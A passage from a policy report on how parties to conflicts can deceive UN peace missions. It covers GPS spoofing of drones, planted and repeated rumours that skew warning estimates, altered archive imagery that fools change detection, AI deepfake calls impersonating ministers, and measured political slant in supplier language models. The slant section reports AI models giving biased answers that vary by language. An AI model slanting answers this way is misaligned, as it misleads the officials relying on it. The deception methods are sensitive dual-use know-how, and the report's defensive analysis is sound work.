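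Whether to centralise data depends on how much worse it is to lose all of it than to lose part of it. For payroll records, ten small losses may be about as bad as one large one. Patrol plans and incident records are more dangerous when lost together, which is a reason to keep some of them apart even where a single platform would be easier to defend.

A central platform doesn't remove copies stored elsewhere either. The Greek break-in that CrowdStrike described started from an exported file and an old leak, neither of which depended on the current state of the mail server. Mission staff also export spreadsheets and email maps, and some contributing countries keep mission data in their own capitals. An intruder who gets one of these copies may find passwords or settings that give access to the main system.

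Until recently, many peacekeeping missions may have been too minor to justify a skilled hacking team's time, especially when a host state can learn about patrols by asking to approve them. AI agents reduce the time needed, so an operator who can pursue 200 organisations in 11 days could add all 11 peacekeeping missions with little extra effort. Missions that share Unite Aware may also share its security flaws.

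## False field data: sensors, radio and reports

A party to a conflict can put false information into a peace mission's records without breaking into its computers. Missions gather much of their information in the field, from drones, satellite images, radio broadcasts and the people their patrols meet, often where an armed group or the host government controls the roads and the airwaves. Staff then enter this information in a database of incidents, and an analyst or a program uses the entries to forecast or map likely violence.

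Blocking accurate data can mislead a mission as effectively as planting false data, because a valley cut off from drones and phone calls looks as quiet on the mission's map as a peaceful one.

### Drones and false positions

A drone's pictures are of little use unless the mission knows where the drone took them. Most drones find their position from GPS satellites, which broadcast the time. A receiver compares the time a signal left a satellite with the time it arrived:

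distance = speed of light × travel time

With signals from four satellites, the receiver can calculate its position and correct its own clock. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away and their signals are very faint on the ground, so a modest transmitter nearby can jam them by drowning them out. In spoofing, the transmitter sends imitation signals with the wrong timing. A timing error of one millionth of a second changes a measured distance by 300 metres.

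A crew usually notices jamming because the receiver loses its position. Spoofing can be harder to spot, since the receiver still gives a position, though a false one. A spoofed drone could film a real column of trucks but record it on the wrong road, which would put a false entry in the mission's database.

Monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), who observed the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine, kept a detailed public record of interference. They began flying long-range drones in October 2014 and, according to GPS World, were reporting GPS interference by that November. In October 2018 they lost contact with a drone after about 35 minutes of intermittent jamming. Defense Mirror's *OSCE Long-range Drone Goes Missing in Donetsk Region* (2018) says the drone was recording movements of Russian military equipment, while Kyiv Post's *OSCE loses drone monitoring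 trucks in Russian-occupied east of Ukraine* mentions only a convoy of trucks. In both accounts, the drone was watching something that one side might have wanted to hide.

The interference grew worse in 2021. OSCE's *Spot Report 6/2021* (2021) describes the first time jamming stopped a drone from taking off. Over the previous two months, 62.5 percent of long-range flights had met GPS interference, three-quarters of them more than once. The monitors relied on these drones most at night and in places they could not reach by road, so they often had no other way to observe.

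On 29 June 2021, jamming affected a drone as it tried to land at its base. The crew lost control on the second attempt, and the drone crashed in a field about four kilometres away. According to the OSCE (2021), its monitors sent two small drones to the crash site the next morning, but neither could reach it, probably because of jamming. In earlier cases, the monitors saw a drone spin out of control near the village of Berdianka, and one of their drones crashed near the front line after more than an hour of interference.

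In several of these cases, the interference affected both of the drone's GPS receivers. The second receiver was a backup in case a part broke, but it did not protect against jamming because both receivers depended on the same faint signals. A second instrument or witness is a check on the first only if it can fail independently.

The OSCE did not say who was responsible. It noted that the source could have been anywhere within tens of kilometres and that its monitors had seen jamming equipment on both sides of the front.

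### Interference in DR Congo and Lebanon

The evidence about who was responsible is stronger in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where Rwanda's army supports the armed group M23. UN experts who monitor sanctions there found that jamming and spoofing near areas under M23 and Rwandan control disrupted UN, humanitarian and commercial flights, as well as surveillance drones, from late May to early August 2024 (United Nations, 2024). On several occasions, pilots of non-military aircraft had to take manual control.

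The experts located three systems. One was on a hill in the Rwandan town of Gisenyi, less than three kilometres from the border, and another was 500 metres from Rwanda's Kamembe airport. They detected the third in the Congolese town of Kanyabayonga shortly after M23 and Rwandan troops captured it. People close to both forces told the experts that M23 and Rwandan troops were responsible. The experts found no sign that the Congolese army or its allies had deployed such systems. Much of this evidence comes from confidential sources, but the systems' locations are consistent with the testimony.

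On 29 October 2024, jamming hit one of the UN mission's drones over a combat zone, and it drifted off course and crashed. A few hours earlier, M23's spokesman had publicly told the mission to stop using its drones.

Varga, Zounmenou and colleagues (2025), in *Midterm report of the Group of Experts*, found that Rwandan forces were still jamming and spoofing. According to another 2025 United Nations report, their use of jamming systems violated the sanctions. In March 2026 the mission's deputy head, Vivian van de Perre, told the Security Council of systematic GPS jamming in urban areas (Africanews, 2026). She cited incidents in Goma and at Kisangani airport, which is far from the front.

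Le Mandat's *UN Experts* reports that several phones belonging to members of the expert group showed them in Sange, a town in DR Congo, when they were in Bujumbura, the largest city in Burundi. If a patrol's reporting app took its location from a phone showing a false position like this, the mission's files could place a shooting in the wrong country.

Comparing GPS with an instrument that does not use satellites can expose such errors. The same experts cited a KLM flight whose air-pressure altimeter showed an altitude of 38,975 feet while its GPS showed 35,850. A patrol using a phone's map has no altimeter to check it against, and may have no reason to doubt the map if it does not know the area.

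The public evidence from Lebanon is weaker. In March 2024, Lebanon complained to the Security Council that Israeli spoofing endangered civil aviation. A July 2024 United Nations report repeated the complaint without endorsing it. The complaint concerned civil flights, so it is not evidence that anyone interfered with the UN mission's own aircraft or drones.

Peacekeepers also jam signals. Defense News' *French UN troops in Lebanon jam, chase off drone coming from Israel* (2026) reports that French soldiers turned back a drone with a hand-aimed device that disrupts radio signals on up to five frequency bands. The mission could not confirm whose drone it was.

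In all these cases, the recorded damage is lost drones, disrupted flights and wrong positions. This is serious, but none of these accounts describes a mission sending troops to the wrong place because of a spoofed signal. Jammers near a front line may also be meant mainly to stop armed drones, with disruption to UN aircraft as a side effect.

### What radar and satellite images can miss

A party can also exploit the limits of a sensor that works properly. The UN mission in Lebanon counts fire across the Blue Line, the boundary between Lebanon and Israel, partly with radar. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)* (2026), the mission's radars detected 52,514 trajectories from south to north and 6,929 from north to south between 21 February and 20 June 2026.

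One trajectory in those figures may represent several projectiles, and almost all of them were rockets, mortar rounds or artillery shells. The radars cannot detect tank rounds, portable anti-tank missiles, light weapons or air-to-ground missiles. The mission recorded 2,418 airstrikes separately. The ratio of about 7.6 to 1 therefore covers only certain kinds of fire, and an accurate comparison of the two sides' attacks would need much more data.

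Changes in the trajectory count over time are harder to interpret. From late April, the armed group Hizbullah increasingly used explosive drones steered through a fibre-optic cable. A forecasting program that relied only on the trajectory count could mistake a switch from rockets to such drones for a fall in violence, even if Hizbullah did not know that the program existed.

Satellite images can fill some of these gaps because a party on the ground cannot deny a satellite access. In May 2025, M23 and its political allies took over an industrial gold mine in eastern DR Congo. Their coordinator later insisted that the mine was inactive apart from small-scale miners working by hand. But Varga and colleagues had satellite images from the intervening months showing road repairs, cleared landslides and more than a dozen heavy vehicles at the pit.

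Troops could defeat that check by parking vehicles under roofs or trees, moving them under cloud cover, or leaving decoys in the open. These methods are old and require no access to computers.

Attackers can use image-editing or image-generating software to add vehicles to an overhead picture or remove them, but they must also get the altered file to the mission, for example through the company or government that supplies it. It is simpler to attach a false date or place to a genuine picture, so that a convoy photographed last year in one district appears to be moving in another this week.

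An attacker could fool a program that detects changes between an older picture and a recent one by altering the older one. Suppose 12 trucks have just arrived at a camp. The attacker could erase them from the new picture, but an analyst may study that picture closely. If the attacker instead adds them to the old picture in the archive, the program finds no change, and an analyst who checks the new picture sees exactly what is there. This scenario is inferred from how the comparison works. The recorded interference described above affected positions, not pictures.

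### Radio monitoring

A mission that uses an AI tool such as Unite Wave to transcribe and translate local broadcasts learns from it only what stations are willing to air. A government or armed group that controls a station can have it report an attack that never happened, or report calm during a real one. It can also block a true report by jamming the frequency or switching off the transmitter. Speakers who know that the UN is listening can use nicknames and proverbs that a keyword search would miss.

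Stations also copy one another. If five stations read out one statement from a rebel spokesman, the tool produces five transcripts, perhaps in three languages. Their wording will differ after translation, so a single statement can look like several accounts.

Even honest broadcasts can go wrong in transcription. Engineers usually measure this with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

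Word error rate gives every word the same weight. If a transcript of the nine-word sentence "The fighters will not enter the town on Friday" leaves out "not", its error rate is 11 percent, the same as if it left out one "the". Only the missing "not" would matter to the people in the town, because it reverses the meaning.

Searches suffer quickly as the error rate rises. Suppose an analyst searches for the three-word name of an armed group, and the tool gets each word wrong independently with probability *e*. The chance that the whole name survives is

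(1 − *e*)³

If *e* is 5 percent, as it might be in a language with plenty of recordings, the search finds about 86 percent of mentions. If *e* is 40 percent, it finds about 22 percent. These rates are invented, but they show why an analyst may see much more about a group in one language than in another, even when stations mention it equally often in both.

Real errors are not independent, which can make things worse. A speech model outputs words that fit both the sound and the language it was trained on, so it tends to replace an unfamiliar village name with a familiar word. It may make the same mistake every time, and then repeating a warning ten times makes it no more likely to get through. Village names and the names of new armed groups are among the most important words in a warning, but they are also among the least likely to have appeared in the model's training data.

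An average error rate for a language is also a poor guide to the tool's accuracy on any single programme. Developers often test on clear recordings of one person reading aloud, whereas a call-in show may have two people shouting over a bad line. Accuracy differs between languages, so a party that wants to avoid attention could make its threats in a language the tool handles badly.

### Patrols, witnesses and planted intelligence

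Dirk Druet points out in *Knives Out* (2025) that peacekeeping missions have few intelligence resources compared with national armies, so they rely heavily on what local people tell them. People talk to patrols because they need protection, which also gives a hostile party an interest in what they say. That party can send someone with a false story, frighten people who know the truth, or block the road. Druet notes that some of the Russian Wagner Group's obstruction in the Central African Republic and Mali seemed intended to stop peacekeepers from documenting abuses.

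Cutting phone and internet service stops many reports at once. *Cybersecurity and UN Peace Operations* (Druet, 2024) reports that the UN mission in Mali had its own satellite internet and could still collect information on violence against protesters during a shutdown. But a mission's own connection does not help villagers without a phone signal send reports.

A party can mislead a mission even about a real event. On 3 May 2024, rockets hit camps for displaced people in the Mugunga district of Goma. The UN experts found that Rwandan soldiers had fired them, which Rwanda denied. The experts counted at least 17 civilians killed, but the Congolese government announced 35 dead and buried 35 coffins. The experts could find no records or reliable testimony to support the government's number, and two names appeared twice on the crosses, with different dates of death.

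The experts concluded that the government's figure remained unverified and might reflect irregularities, which does not prove a deliberate lie. Using the official figure would still distort any program that ranks places by deaths, because it would make the attack look about twice as deadly. The experts also reported that the Congolese army had fired rockets earlier that morning from less than 500 metres away from the site where civilians died. An account that left this out could be accurate and still hide a reason why the camp was in danger.

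In the 2024 paper, Druet warns that hackers could plant "false intelligence" that causes a mission to act wrongly, potentially with fatal results. The 2025 essay describes how an attacker could use it to provoke the mission into acting against the attacker's rivals or to lead peacekeepers into an ambush.

Both versions depend on the attacker knowing how the mission responds. A false report of a rebel camp would achieve little if the mission only ever sent a patrol to look. The report would be more useful against a unit with orders to fight, such as the Force Intervention Brigade of the UN mission in DR Congo, which has carried out offensive operations. The brigade has also had devices for intercepting mobile phones, so an armed group that suspected the brigade was listening could stage a conversation. To set an ambush, the attacker needs to know only which road a patrol will probably take,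 and the host authorities may learn this when they approve the patrol.

Druet writes that malicious actors could "conceivably" do this but cites no case, so it should count only as a possibility. A case would also be hard to recognise. After an ambush, investigators may find that the tip was false without learning whether the informant lied, repeated a rumour or described a group that had since moved.

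Druet considers it more likely that states will misuse genuine information from missions, for example to pick assassination targets or punish witnesses. This danger can also distort what a mission knows. If villagers believe the authorities will learn who spoke to a patrol, many will stop talking, and those who still talk may be the ones with the least to fear from the authorities.

### The event database

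Druet recalls that in the early 2000s a mission's analysts might have kept incident spreadsheets and interview notes on individual computers. A false entry then misled only the people who opened that file, but in a shared system such as Unite Aware it misleads everyone who uses the map.

Outsiders can influence the database without access to it, because people decide what counts as an incident. Between 2 June and the end of October 2024, the Islamic State (Da'esh) published 111 claims of attacks by its Congolese affiliate, sometimes within 24 hours of the attack. Until a mission reaches a remote village, it may have only the attacker's account, which gives the attacker the first chance to shape what is recorded about the place, the target and the number of dead.

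Staff also have to decide when two reports describe the same event. Suppose a trader reports six dead near a bridge on Monday, and a priest reports eight dead in the next village on Tuesday. If staff or software wrongly merge the reports, a real attack is lost from the record, and if they wrongly keep them apart, one attack is counted twice. A strict rule for merging leaves more duplicates, while a loose rule merges more separate attacks. An armed group that understood the rule could exploit a strict one by changing a few details in each copy of a rumour, or a loose one by carrying out two attacks close together.

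### How repeated reports become a warning

Early warning tools and human analysts both have to combine reports, and they can mistake copies for independent evidence, like the desk officer who finds three links to one Russian announcement. Suppose the chance of an attack on a village next week is 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. A warning from an informant is four times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. Each independent warning therefore multiplies the odds by four:

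odds after *n* warnings = (1 ÷ 19) × 4ⁿ

If the later warnings only repeat the first, they add nothing, and the odds stay at 4 to 19.

| Warnings received | Chance of attack if they are independent | Chance if all repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 46% | 17% |
| 3 | 77% | 17% |

Suppose the mission sends its only spare patrol when the chance passes 50 percent. An adversary who wants that patrol out of the way can plant the same story three times, perhaps through a trader, a radio presenter and a call to the mission's hotline. A system that treats the three reports as independent puts the chance at 77 percent, and the patrol leaves, possibly from the village the adversary means to attack.

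Recognising the copies lowers the estimate only to 17 percent, which is still too high. The factor of four applies only to an informant who is more likely to speak when an attack is coming. Someone who planted the story would have done so whether or not an attack was coming, so the warning is no evidence and the estimate should stay at the original 5 percent. The mission would have to know where the story began as well as how many people repeated it.

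Treating every repeated warning as a copy is also unsafe. Three families who separately saw armed men may use the same words, especially after translation, and their reports would justify the 77 percent figure.

False alarms also weaken later warnings. Suppose an honest informant would warn the mission in 40 percent of cases when an attack was coming and in 10 percent when it was not, which gives the factor of four. An adversary now spreads similar rumours in a fifth of all weeks, whether or not an attack is coming. The chance that the mission hears at least one warning becomes

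- 1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 52 percent if an attack is coming
- 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28 percent if it is not

The factor falls from 4 to about 1.9. A warning now raises the estimated chance of an attack from 5 percent to only 9 percent, so commanders have good reason to take less notice of even honest informants.

The same arithmetic applies to silence. With the original figures, an informant stays silent 60 percent of the time before an attack and 90 percent of the time otherwise, so silence multiplies the odds of an attack by two-thirds. If informants in three villages are silent, a program that treats them as independent lowers the chance of an attack from 5 percent to about 1.5 percent. But if all three villages rely on a phone mast that an armed group has just disabled, their silence is not evidence of safety. The correct estimate is at least 5 percent, and probably higher, because armed groups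 may cut communications before they attack. The program can account for this only if the database records that the villages were out of contact, not just that they sent no reports.

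## AI-made impersonation and disinformation

A single call can mislead a diplomat if the caller looks and sounds like a trusted colleague, whereas a planted rumour usually has to reach a mission by several routes before anyone acts on it. AI has made such imitations, known as deepfakes, cheap to produce, along with false pictures and recordings aimed at the public. Fakes aimed at the public worry peace missions because crowds have attacked peacekeepers after false stories about them spread. Impostors have used AI against diplomats and their governments in several recent cases, but the best-known disinformation campaigns against peace missions seem not to have involved AI.

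### What an imitation needs

Voice-cloning software learns from recordings of thousands of people to separate the words in a sentence from the pitch, accent and rhythm that make a speaker recognisable. It can then copy those qualities from a short sample of a new voice and generate any sentence in that voice. In 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a system that needed three seconds of speech. According to Cyprus Mail's *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (2026), police supporting an Interpol campaign now warn that small amounts of online material are enough.

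Impersonating someone on a live video call is much harder than faking a voicemail, which the attacker can regenerate until it sounds right and which nobody can interrupt. On a video call, an actor sits in front of a camera while software tracks the actor's head, eyes and mouth and draws the target's face over them. To keep up at 25 frames a second, the software must process each frame within 40 milliseconds. A second program converts the actor's voice into the target's. Because a person is doing the talking, the impersonator can answer questions.

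Diplomats are good targets for AI impersonation. Foreign ministers speak in public almost every week, so clean samples of their voices and faces are easy to find. Their counterparts live in many time zones, may have met them only once or twice, and often talk to them in a second language, so a call at an odd hour or a strange phrase isn't suspicious in itself.

Officials also do urgent business on consumer apps, where a message from a new number under a minister's name looks fairly normal. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, notes that the messaging app Signal is popular with US foreign officials. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio was in the Signal group that discussed bombing Yemen and mistakenly included a journalist.

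### Calls from false ministers

In October 2023 the African Union (AU) reported that impostors had used deepfake video to pose as Moussa Faki, the chair of its Commission, in calls to several European capitals. They had arranged the calls from fake email addresses in the name of Faki's deputy chief of staff, according to Global Voices (2023). The AU said it requests high-level meetings only by note verbale, a formal written message between governments or organisations.

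In September 2024 an unknown person posed as Dmytro Kuleba, who had left office as Ukraine's foreign minister two weeks earlier, on a Zoom call with Senator Ben Cardin, chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Information Security Buzz describes the call as a suspected attempt at election interference. According to a Senate security notice that the US press reported at the time, the caller looked and sounded like Kuleba. The caller pressed Cardin about the coming election and asked whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin and his staff found this out of character, ended the call and contacted the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

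In mid-June 2025, someone using an AI-generated voice impersonated US Secretary of State Marco Rubio on Signal, contacting three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress and leaving voicemails for at least two of them. TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers* cites a State Department cable that gives the likely aim as "gaining access to information or accounts". Fortune (2025) reported that the cable did not identify the recipients. The cable went to all posts on 3 July, more than two weeks after the messages.

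According to a State Department cable, the campaign to impersonate Rubio with AI posed no direct cyber threat to the department, but a third party could expose shared information if the impostor compromised the people targeted (Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025)). A foreign minister's phone may hold messages from dozens of governments, so compromising one minister could expose many of those messages.

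The most important case of 2026 was a live video call shortly before a NATO summit in Ankara. Thanos Dokos, national security adviser to the Greek prime minister, thought he was speaking to Rustem Umerov, then secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council. He was actually speaking to Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, a Russian duo known as Vovan and Lexus who have hoaxed foreign politicians for about a decade.

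Dokos explained in a television interview, reported by Proto Thema, why he had believed the call was genuine. The messages before the call used the official letterheads and usual wording of the two sides. He had spoken to the real Umerov a week earlier, and they had left some matters open. The man on the screen responded naturally to whatever Dokos said.

Dokos became suspicious only near the end of the call, when the false Umerov kept repeating that people in the Ukrainian government might cause another incident like the recent discovery of a Ukrainian drone off the Greek island of Lefkada. Dokos could not tell whether this was a language problem. After the call he informed Greece's intelligence service and phoned the real Umerov on another pretext, which confirmed that the caller had been an impostor.

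How much AI the duo used is disputed. To Vima reported that the prime minister's office blamed "highly advanced artificial intelligence technology", while Vovan said, "We simply wrote an email from Gmail to his office, and they answered us." In an interview relayed by Dnews' *Από την «εξαιρετικά προηγμένη AI»... στο Gmail*, the pair said they sent eight emails before they got an answer, then used make-up, wigs and software that altered their image and voice. The accounts are compatible, since an email could have won the meeting and altered video could have made the impersonation convincing. Both sides also have a reason to slant their accounts, because exceptional technology would make Athens look less careless and simpler methods would make the hoaxers look cleverer.

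Greek officials insist that Dokos revealed nothing classified, but he discussed the coming Greek elections, joint work on drones and a visit to Kyiv by the head of Greek intelligence. He also warned that Ukraine could lose Greece's support after a second drone incident. Moscow gains more from publishing that warning than from just knowing it.

The same duo had used Umerov's name in the Baltic states. Deividas Matulionis, an adviser to Lithuania's president, knew Umerov and was almost certain he was speaking to the real one. He believes AI imitated the voice. According to Zaxid.net, a Ukrainian news site, the Lithuanians checked the call after the false Umerov proposed permanent contact among the Baltic presidents' advisers, and found that only four digits of the phone number matched the real one. By then Matulionis had described an upcoming meeting of the three Baltic presidents and Lithuania's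 attempts to buy drone-detecting radars.

Madis Roll, security adviser to Estonia's president, took a similar call in May. ERR News' *President's adviser received a phishing call from Russian hoaxers* does not mention AI but reports that Russian outlets released excerpts of the recording in July and claimed that Roll had offered to help coordinate attacks on St Petersburg. Roll says he discussed cooperation with Ukraine to keep drones out of Estonia.

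In such a case, the imitation is only used to get a recording of a real official. A detector would correctly identify Roll's voice as genuine, but Estonia would still have to explain what the editors had cut.

### Who was responsible

| Case | Evidence of AI | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| False AU chair, 2023 | The AU reported altered video | No state shown to be responsible |
| False Kuleba, 2024 | Convincing live likeness | Unknown |
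| False Rubio, 2025 | AI-generated voice and text, according to the cable | No suspect named |
| False Umerov in Greece, Lithuania and Estonia, 2026 | Altered image and voice in Greece; suspected voice imitation in Lithuania; none reported in Estonia | Vovan and Lexus; no public proof of state orders |
| Written messages in Umerov's name, 2026 | None reported | Unknown |
| Theft of Signal backup keys, 2026 | None reported | Russian intelligence, according to the FBI |

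Matulionis thinks Russian intelligence organised his call. The duo's links to the Russian state are well attested, though they don't prove that an agency chose their targets. Germany's domestic intelligence service says the two spread false information in the interest of Russia's leadership. President Putin gave them the Order of Friendship in 2024, according to the Ukrainian outlet Babel. European Pravda, a Ukrainian news site unconnected with the Pravda network, reports that they have admitted receiving money from Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company.

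They also managed without AI for years. In 2020 they phoned Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, in the name of UN Secretary-General António Guterres.

The Rubio cable mentioned a separate email campaign from April 2025, which industry partners attributed to a hacker associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service. The senders posed as a State Department official and knew the department's naming conventions well. But neither the cable nor US officials blamed Russia for the Rubio impersonation.

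The case in the table most clearly attributed to a state is ordinary phishing. In June 2026 the FBI warned that Russian intelligence officers were trying to steal the backup recovery keys of high-risk Signal users (Muncaster, 2026, *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*).

Interfax-Ukraine's *Umerov reports new wave of fraudulent appeals to intl partners* covers a second wave of messages in Umerov's name, after one in March. By October he was head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, and unknown people were using his name to ask diplomats about Ukraine's negotiations during a period of intense diplomacy. According to UNN's *Unknown individuals are attempting to obtain information about Ukraine’s international negotiations*, it was unclear whether anyone had given them confidential information.

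### False stories about peacekeepers

Disinformation against a peace mission is aimed at the people who live around it. It can cost lives and, by breaking trust, cut off the information that villagers would otherwise bring to patrols. UN Peacekeeping gives three examples:

- In July 2022, hostility towards the UN mission in the DR Congo grew at the same time as violent protests. Civilians and peacekeepers died, and the mission could not safely use about 400 vehicles.
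- In December 2022, a disinformation campaign preceded an attack in Aqibiyah, southern Lebanon, that killed one peacekeeper and injured three.
- In 2023, false and misleading stories surged in Mali as the UN mission there withdrew.

The UN says only that hostility "coincided" with the Congolese protests and that the Lebanese campaign "preceded" the attack, which leaves the cause open. Either could have contributed to the violence, or real anger could have caused both the violence and the false stories. Druet points out that missions' failures to protect civilians, sexual abuse by peacekeepers and other failings have long damaged their reputations, and that false stories now mix with these grievances.

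During the DR Congo's Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020, peacekeepers were protecting health workers while also fighting an armed group, and rumours spread that they were executing the sick. Protesters burned a UN office near Beni. Druet presents the episode as a mixture of misinformation and disinformation in a climate of fear, not as a foreign operation.

The evidence of state involvement is strongest in Mali and the Central African Republic, where disinformation against the missions coincided with the arrival of the Russian Wagner Group. Druet quotes Albert Trithart of the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank, who writes that researchers traced much of it to local civil society groups and media outlets with financial ties to Russia. Trithart cautions that its origins are hard to identify. The stories accused the missions of arming rebels and working against national armies,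 and the same channels helped mobilise protests. The financial ties are good evidence of Russian backing, but they do not establish who wrote a given story. Druet does not attribute the Congolese protests or the Lebanese attack to Russia.

None of these accounts mentions AI. The Congolese protests took place four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Lebanese attack came two weeks after. False stories can also spread offline. In Abyei, a disputed area between Sudan and South Sudan, they spread through markets, churches and community leaders, according to Miyashita and Sundelin's *Weapons of war*.

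In the UN's 2025 survey of peacekeeping staff, 68 percent of respondents said misinformation and disinformation had a moderate to severe effect on their work, and 76 percent said the same about their safety. In the four largest missions, 44 percent saw misinformation or disinformation becoming more common.

The 76 percent figure for 2025 does not show that the danger rose from the previous year, because unlike the 2024 figure, it includes people who called the effect on their safety "moderate". UN Peacekeeping's *Promoting Information Integrity and Tackling Harmful Information in Peacekeeping Settings* reports that in 2024, 42 percent of respondents in the largest missions called the effect "critical" or "severe", down from 74 percent a year earlier. The surveys also measure what staff perceive, which may depend on recent events as much as on the number of false stories.

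Newer campaigns probably use AI. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, reports that AI is now "fully embedded" in Russian and Chinese information operations and that AI-made videos and images have become the norm, though this finding covers foreign manipulation in general, not missions specifically. A plausible next step is a fake recording that uses a mission commander's voice to promise weapons to rebels. Voice samples are easy to get because commanders and spokespeople speak on the radio, often on the UN's own stations. The recording would support an accusation that many listeners have already heard. A crowd can gather in an hour, and disproving the recording might take the mission a day.

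### How well people and software detect fakes

People often fail to recognise synthetic voices. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Kimberly Mai and colleagues, 2023) reports that 529 people who heard genuine and synthetic speech in English and Mandarin spotted the fakes 73 percent of the time. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, 2025), listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 percent of the time, and recognised a synthetic voice as synthetic only about 60 percent of the time. Both experiments used older voice-generation technology than attackers have in late 2026, so listeners today would probably do worse.

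Detection software learns the traces that particular generators leave, so it can miss the output of a generator it has not seen. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Nuria Alejandra Chandra and colleagues (2025), tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. It used a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores were about 50 percent lower for video and 48 percent lower for audio than on earlier test sets, so a detector that had been nearly perfect would be close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

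Even a good detector would struggle with how rare fakes are. Suppose a ministry takes 10,000 calls a month, two of them fake, and its software catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine calls. It would produce

- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 correct alerts
- 9,998 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false ones

Fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct. If staff hung up at every alert, they would insult 200 real callers a month. But they could ring back about ten people each working day, so a detector with these figures would be useful for deciding whom to check.

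Visible flaws are becoming a less reliable way to spot deepfakes. In May 2026 Singapore's police published clips of a staged Zoom call in which criminals showed deepfakes of the prime minister, Canada's foreign minister and others, and took at least S$4.9 million from one victim. MustShareNews' *Deepfakes of PM Wong & other senior govt officials* lists the flaws, such as lips out of step with the sound and participants who all shared one window. These came from playing recordings over a call. An impersonator using live imitation, like the one Dokos saw, would not appear in a window with other participants and can respond to questions.

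Most of these victims became suspicious because of what the caller said or asked for, and then checked by another route. Cardin's staff asked the State Department, Dokos phoned Umerov, and the victim in Singapore contacted the real cabinet secretary. Police also advise ending the call and using a number you already trust. But in Greece, Lithuania and Singapore, the victims checked only after they had talked or paid. Calls that never made anyone suspicious would be missing from the record, so these cases can't show how often people are fooled.

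### What a content label can prove

The maker of a recording can label it to show its origin. Under the C2PA standard, developed by a group of technology and media companies, a camera or editing program attaches a record of where a file came from and how the software changed it. The camera or program computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed.

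A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed this exact file. It doesn't prove that the scene was real, since a camera can photograph a screen, or that the key's owner signed the file, since someone may have stolen the key. A missing signature proves almost nothing, because many cameras don't add signatures and many apps remove them when people share a file.

The developer of an AI generator can watermark its output by hiding a faint pattern in everything it makes, as Google does with SynthID. A matching detector then looks for the pattern. Finding it is strong evidence that the file came from that generator. If the detector doesn't find it, the attacker may still have used another generator, including one whose code anyone can download and run without a watermark.

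Neither method helps much with a live call, which normally carries no signature that the other side can check. Labels suit recordings that an organisation publishes itself. A UN procedure dated July 2026 covers the use of AI-generated audiovisual content. A mission could also sign its commander's statements so that journalists could tell them from fakes. But a villager who hears a clip on the radio, or hears about it in a market, has no file to check and must decide whether to believe the person repeating it.

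## Control by suppliers, host states and contributing countries

A supplier, a contributing country or a host state can interfere with an AI system without forging anything or breaking in, because each lawfully controls part of it. The supplier runs the model, the contributing country's contingent flies the drone, and the host government decides which radio frequencies the mission may use.

### Political slant in models

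A company that supplies a language model can influence its answers by choosing the training text and instructing the people who rate answers in the second round of training. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can also add standing instructions that users never see, filter answers, or replace the model with a new version. If a ministry runs a copy on its own computers, the company can influence the answers only through training.

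Official measurements of political slant in AI models mostly concern Chinese models. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST reported that models from China's DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The evaluators used a set of politically sensitive questions to compare DeepSeek with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

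CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the tests, later examined Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A ministry that checked the model only in English would miss most of this slant, which would mainly affect staff working in Chinese.

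CAISI is an interested party. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* notes that CAISI called Chinese models "adversary AI" in its DeepSeek report, which followed a White House plan calling for such evaluations. CAISI's figures may well be right, but its test looks only for the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so it cannot detect a slant towards Washington.

Researchers have found slant in Western models too. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) compared how favourably models described thousands of political figures. Western and non-Western models differed in how favourably they described leading figures in geopolitical conflicts, and Western models also differed among themselves. The same model's assessment of a person could also differ between Chinese and English, much as Waight and colleagues found for China's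 leaders.

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a task closer to diplomats' work: responding to crisis scenarios involving different countries. The models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain, although six of the seven came from American or European companies.

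A slant measured in an AI model's output doesn't prove that a government ordered it. The slant may come from the training text, or from rules such as China's, which require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The Challenges Forum predicts that tools built on American systems will bias UN early warning and skew the distribution of aid if missions adopt them uncritically, but it cites no measurements.

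### Laws that let a government demand data

A company that hosts a chatbot can usually read what officials type and the documents the tool retrieves, and its government may be able to demand them. *Europe wants to be rid of Microsoft, but how?* (van Kempen, 2026) lists three American legal powers: the CLOUD Act, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and national security letters. US authorities can require a company to cooperate even when the data is in Europe, and secrecy rules may keep the customer from finding out. The article covers an event held by Nextcloud, which sells an alternative to Microsoft's products, but the laws are public.

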